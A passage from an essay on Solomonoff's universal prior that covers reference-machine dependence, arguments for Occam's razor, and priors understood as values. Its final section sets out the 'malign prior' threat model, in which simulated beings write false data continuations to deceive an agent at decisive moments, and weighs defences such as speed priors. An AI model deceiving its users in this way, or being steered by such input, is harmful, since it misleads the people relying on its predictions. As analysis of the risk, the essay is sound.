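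For example, an agent could number the sources in any order that a program can generate and give the $i$-th one the weight $1/(i(i+1))$, so that the weights add up to one. If the first source is a process that takes a page to describe, the agent can lose at most one bit to somebody who knew that process from the start. If "always green" comes in millionth place, the agent can lose at most 40 bits to somebody who knew that from the start, but it eventually learns either source.

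The coin flips that feed the machine don't have to be fair either, which fits Grau-Moya and colleagues' proof about other ways of drawing programs. Suppose a 1 comes up nine times in ten. A program of a hundred 1s then has a weight of about $2^{-15}$, while a program of twenty 0s has a weight of about $2^{-66}$. The longer program gets about $2^{51}$ times the weight of the shorter one, and the resulting prior is still universal.

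Sterkenburg writes that "We got out what we put in, after all," because once we define the universal prior as a mixture over computable sources instead of through a universal machine, the argument for Occam's razor becomes the claim that predictors which assume a computable source are reliable when the source is computable.

This argument is convincing about reliability in the long run. But an agent with limited data also cares how many bits it loses, which depends heavily on the weights. Losing 40 bits on "always green" is much worse than losing 4. Hutter's result that no short rule for assigning weights can improve on $2^{-K(m)}$ by more than a constant supports simplicity only relative to a reference machine, because "short" means short on that machine. By the 2013 theorem, even the perverse ordering, which puts the baroque process first, is equivalent to feeding coin flips to some universal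 machine. Simplicity therefore helps only if there are independent grounds for preferring some machines to others, and the attempts to identify a natural language show how hard such grounds are to find.

According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff set out in the 1960s to find something like Carnap's logical probability, which was meant to depend on no empirical facts. For a long time he regarded the universal prior's dependence on a machine as "a serious flaw in the concept". In his later writings he accepted that the choice of machine is subjective and is where an agent's prior information enters. Carnap had similarly moved from a single favoured measure of confirmation to a family of them.

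On Solomonoff's later view, universal and source-tuned priors differ in degree. Choosing a machine on which barcodes have short programs tunes the prior to barcodes while keeping the protection that dominance gives if the data come from another source. However, an agent that tunes its prior this way can count the same evidence twice. This happens if, for example, it chooses Python as the reference machine because the known laws of physics are fairly short in it, then updates on the observations that revealed those laws.

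### Too many hypotheses to believe them all

A different argument for simplicity uses only the fact that probabilities add up to one. In any prior over infinitely many programs, at most $1/\varepsilon$ programs can have a probability of $\varepsilon$ or more, or the total would exceed one. Every program longer than the longest of these has a probability below $\varepsilon$. This holds for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, so sufficiently long programs are each improbable under every such prior, even one that favors complicated theories.

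The proof is sound, but it doesn't determine which of two hypotheses is more probable. In the emerald example, the program for "green" had 40 bits and the program for "grue" had 60. A prior that gives "grue" a probability of 0.9 and "green" a probability of $10^{-30}$ is still consistent with the proof, as long as the probabilities of all programs sum to one. A prior may also give longer programs more weight up to a million bits, provided the weights eventually fall off beyond that.

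The argument shows only that nearly all hypotheses must be improbable, which has no special connection to length. If an agent lists all programs in any order, their probabilities must shrink towards zero along the list, because otherwise the sum would be infinite. Even if the probabilities were shuffled at random among the programs, sufficiently long programs would still be improbable, and so would programs sufficiently late in any other list. Occam's razor is the much more specific claim that, among the theories people actually compare, which are mostly short, the simpler one deserves more belief.

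### Priors as degrees of caring

Each of these arguments treats a prior as a set of beliefs, which might be more or less reasonable. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers another view, in which all possible worlds are real and the probability an agent gives to a world expresses how much the agent cares about what happens there.

An agent's prior can be read as a measure of how much it cares about each possible world, because decisions depend on probabilities only through their products with values. Suppose a jeweller thinks it 90 per cent likely that emeralds will stay green. If she promises a customer that they will, she gains 1 unit if she is right and loses 10 if they turn out to be grue. Her expected gain is $0.9\cdot1-0.1\cdot10=-0.1$, so she makes no promise. Now suppose that both worlds exist, each with a jeweller in it, and that she gives a weight of 0.9 to what happens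 in the world where emeralds stay green and 0.1 to what happens in the other. The calculation and her decision are the same, so her choices cannot show which description is right.

Benya applies this to the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematically possible world exists, in a version where none is more real than any other. In some of those worlds, everything has gone as it has here, but purple pumpkins are about to fall from the sky. On the caring view, people should still plan for a day without pumpkins because they care more about worlds with short descriptions. Some people in the other worlds will be hit by pumpkins, but the plan is mainly meant to benefit people in the simpler worlds.

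Benya finds much of this plausible but doubts that anyone's concern falls off as steeply as the universal prior requires. In one example, a voice from nowhere tells everybody on Earth that they live in such a multiverse. If specifying the voice takes 1,000 extra bits, the prior implies that a world with the voice should matter $2^{1000}$ times less than the same world without it. Benya cares somewhat less about a world with one such disorderly event, but nowhere near that much less.

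A commenter on the essay objected that the move can rescue any theory. If the universe is so large that every physically possible thing happens somewhere, someone who insists that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter can say that he cares mostly about the copies of himself for whom this is true, and no telescope will ever prove him wrong. The commenter also imagined two groups who use different reference machines and so expect different results from a particle collider. After the experiment, the group that had expected the wrong result could say that it had made no prediction and had merely learned that it was in one of the worlds it cared less about. Scott Garrabrant, who had defended the caring view, conceded that there is no objective difference between his position and the teapot case. He said that, from his point of view, simple worlds really are more important, much as killing really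 is wrong.

The objection seems serious to me. A prior is partly meant to let a surprise count against whoever was surprised, and the caring view removes this. It also makes it hard to ask whether an agent should start from the universal prior, because if priors are values, an agent that starts from a different one cares about different things and hasn't made a mistake.

Dai connects caring to dominance in his comment on Benya's essay. He argues that a human brain holds a finite amount of information, so people can't distribute their concern in a way that differs too much from some universal prior. An agent that uses a universal prior will therefore look fairly reasonable to us even if its values are wrong from our perspective. But the limit on how far people can differ from the prior is very loose. If it takes a billion bits to describe how somebody's concern is distributed, that person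 may give a world $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ times the weight that the universal prior assigns it. Dai also warned against treating the universal prior as a standard for what people ought to care about, and suspected that it might be a distraction from finding the right answer. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a later post that builds on his work, goes further and argues that a 10 per cent chance of rain doesn't refer to any tangible fact about the world. It also argues that the usual definitions of probability fail, so something else will have to replace the concept.

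### Programs with people inside

One can accept that priors are beliefs and that the universal prior dominates every computable rival, and still raise the last objection. The essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that some of the programs in the prior's sum may compute whole universes with intelligent inhabitants, who may have their own reasons to influence what the agent predicts.

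The argument relies on the fact that the universal prior ignores running time. A short program can specify some simple laws of physics and run them for longer than any real machine could. If life evolves in that universe, its inhabitants may come to understand the universal prior and work out that an agent somewhere bases important decisions on it. They may also realise that a short program generates their own universe, and that adding a few bits would make it print whatever is written at some conspicuous place. They can then simulate the agent's world to obtain an exact copy of the agent's observations so far, and write it there. The extended program now fits all of the agent's data. When the agent faces a decision they want to influence, they write a false continuation of the data.

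The agent's prediction depends on how long the simulators' program is compared with an honest one. An honest program has to specify the laws of the agent's universe and then pick out one camera from everything in it. The simulators' program has to specify the laws of their universe, where to read in it, and which of their messages is meant for this agent. The figures below are invented.

| Length in bits | Honest program | Simulators' program |
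|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 500 | 400 |
| Where to read the output | 300 | 50 |
| Which message is for this agent | – | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 600 |

With these figures, the simulators' program has $2^{200}$ times the weight of the honest one, and the agent will believe almost anything the simulators write. If 80 bits are enough to pick out the camera, the honest program takes 580 bits and is about a million times as probable as the simulators' program. Nobody knows the programs' real lengths, which depend on the reference machine.

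Believing such a program resembles believing that emeralds are grue, except that a program that switches from green to blue has to contain the date, while the simulators' program doesn't because its inhabitants work out the best moment for themselves. The reply to the Born-rule argument was that a program needs extra bits to specify when it departs from the past pattern. That reply is much weaker against the simulators.

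Dominance still limits the damage, at least when measured by log loss. The agent can lose at most about 800 bits in total relative to a predictor that believed the honest program from the start. Each deception adds to this loss, because the false continuation fails to appear, and Bayes' rule then removes the program that predicted it. If each deception adds at least 20 bits, there can be at most 40 of them. This limit is much less reassuring for an agent whose choices are permanent than for a forecaster, because one false prediction at the right moment might be all that the simulators want.

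One reply is that the inhabitants are part of a program, so they can't compute the universal prior. In the discussion of the forum post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant held that the argument therefore needs a gap between the power required to use the prior and the power required to understand it well enough to control it. The participant thought it was an open question whether such a gap exists. Another answered that such gaps are extremely common, since several algorithms usually solve the same problem and some are far more efficient than others. People do reason successfully about things they can't compute, as in the convergence theorem and the human player's policy in the busy-beaver game. But the simulators need to know a lot, including which agents use the prior, on which reference machine, and what those agents will observe, and general reasoning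 may not get them that far.

The argument as stated doesn't require minds to be simple, because the program contains laws of physics rather than a description of a mind, and the minds develop while it runs. Another reply, that minds aren't simple, therefore doesn't address the argument, even though AIXI, the neatest formal definition of a general intelligence, is uncomputable and existing intelligent systems look complicated.

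Penalising running time is a more promising change. Under either of the speed priors, a universe that needs $10^{60}$ steps before anyone in it can write a message incurs a penalty of about 200 bits. That would cancel the simulators' whole advantage in the table if the honest program ran instantly, but that program is extremely slow too, because it computes the agent's universe from its laws. A speed prior would rank both below quick rules of thumb that have no inhabitants, such as the rule that neighbouring pixels tend to match.

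An agent could also hedge as in the till example, giving the universal prior one per cent of its initial belief alongside a tuned model. While the tuned model keeps predicting well, the universal prior's share shrinks, and simulators can shift the agent's probabilities by no more than that share. Simulators can gain more influence when the tuned model fails, as the strict barcode model did at the first misprint.

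Part of this problem also affects people who have never heard of the universal prior. Anyone who thinks simple laws of nature are more probable than complicated ones has to consider that a universe with simpler laws than ours might contain a simulation of ours. If the people running the simulation never interfere, an agent that believes it is simulated will still predict its observations well. It may be wrong about what causes those observations, and no further data could correct it.
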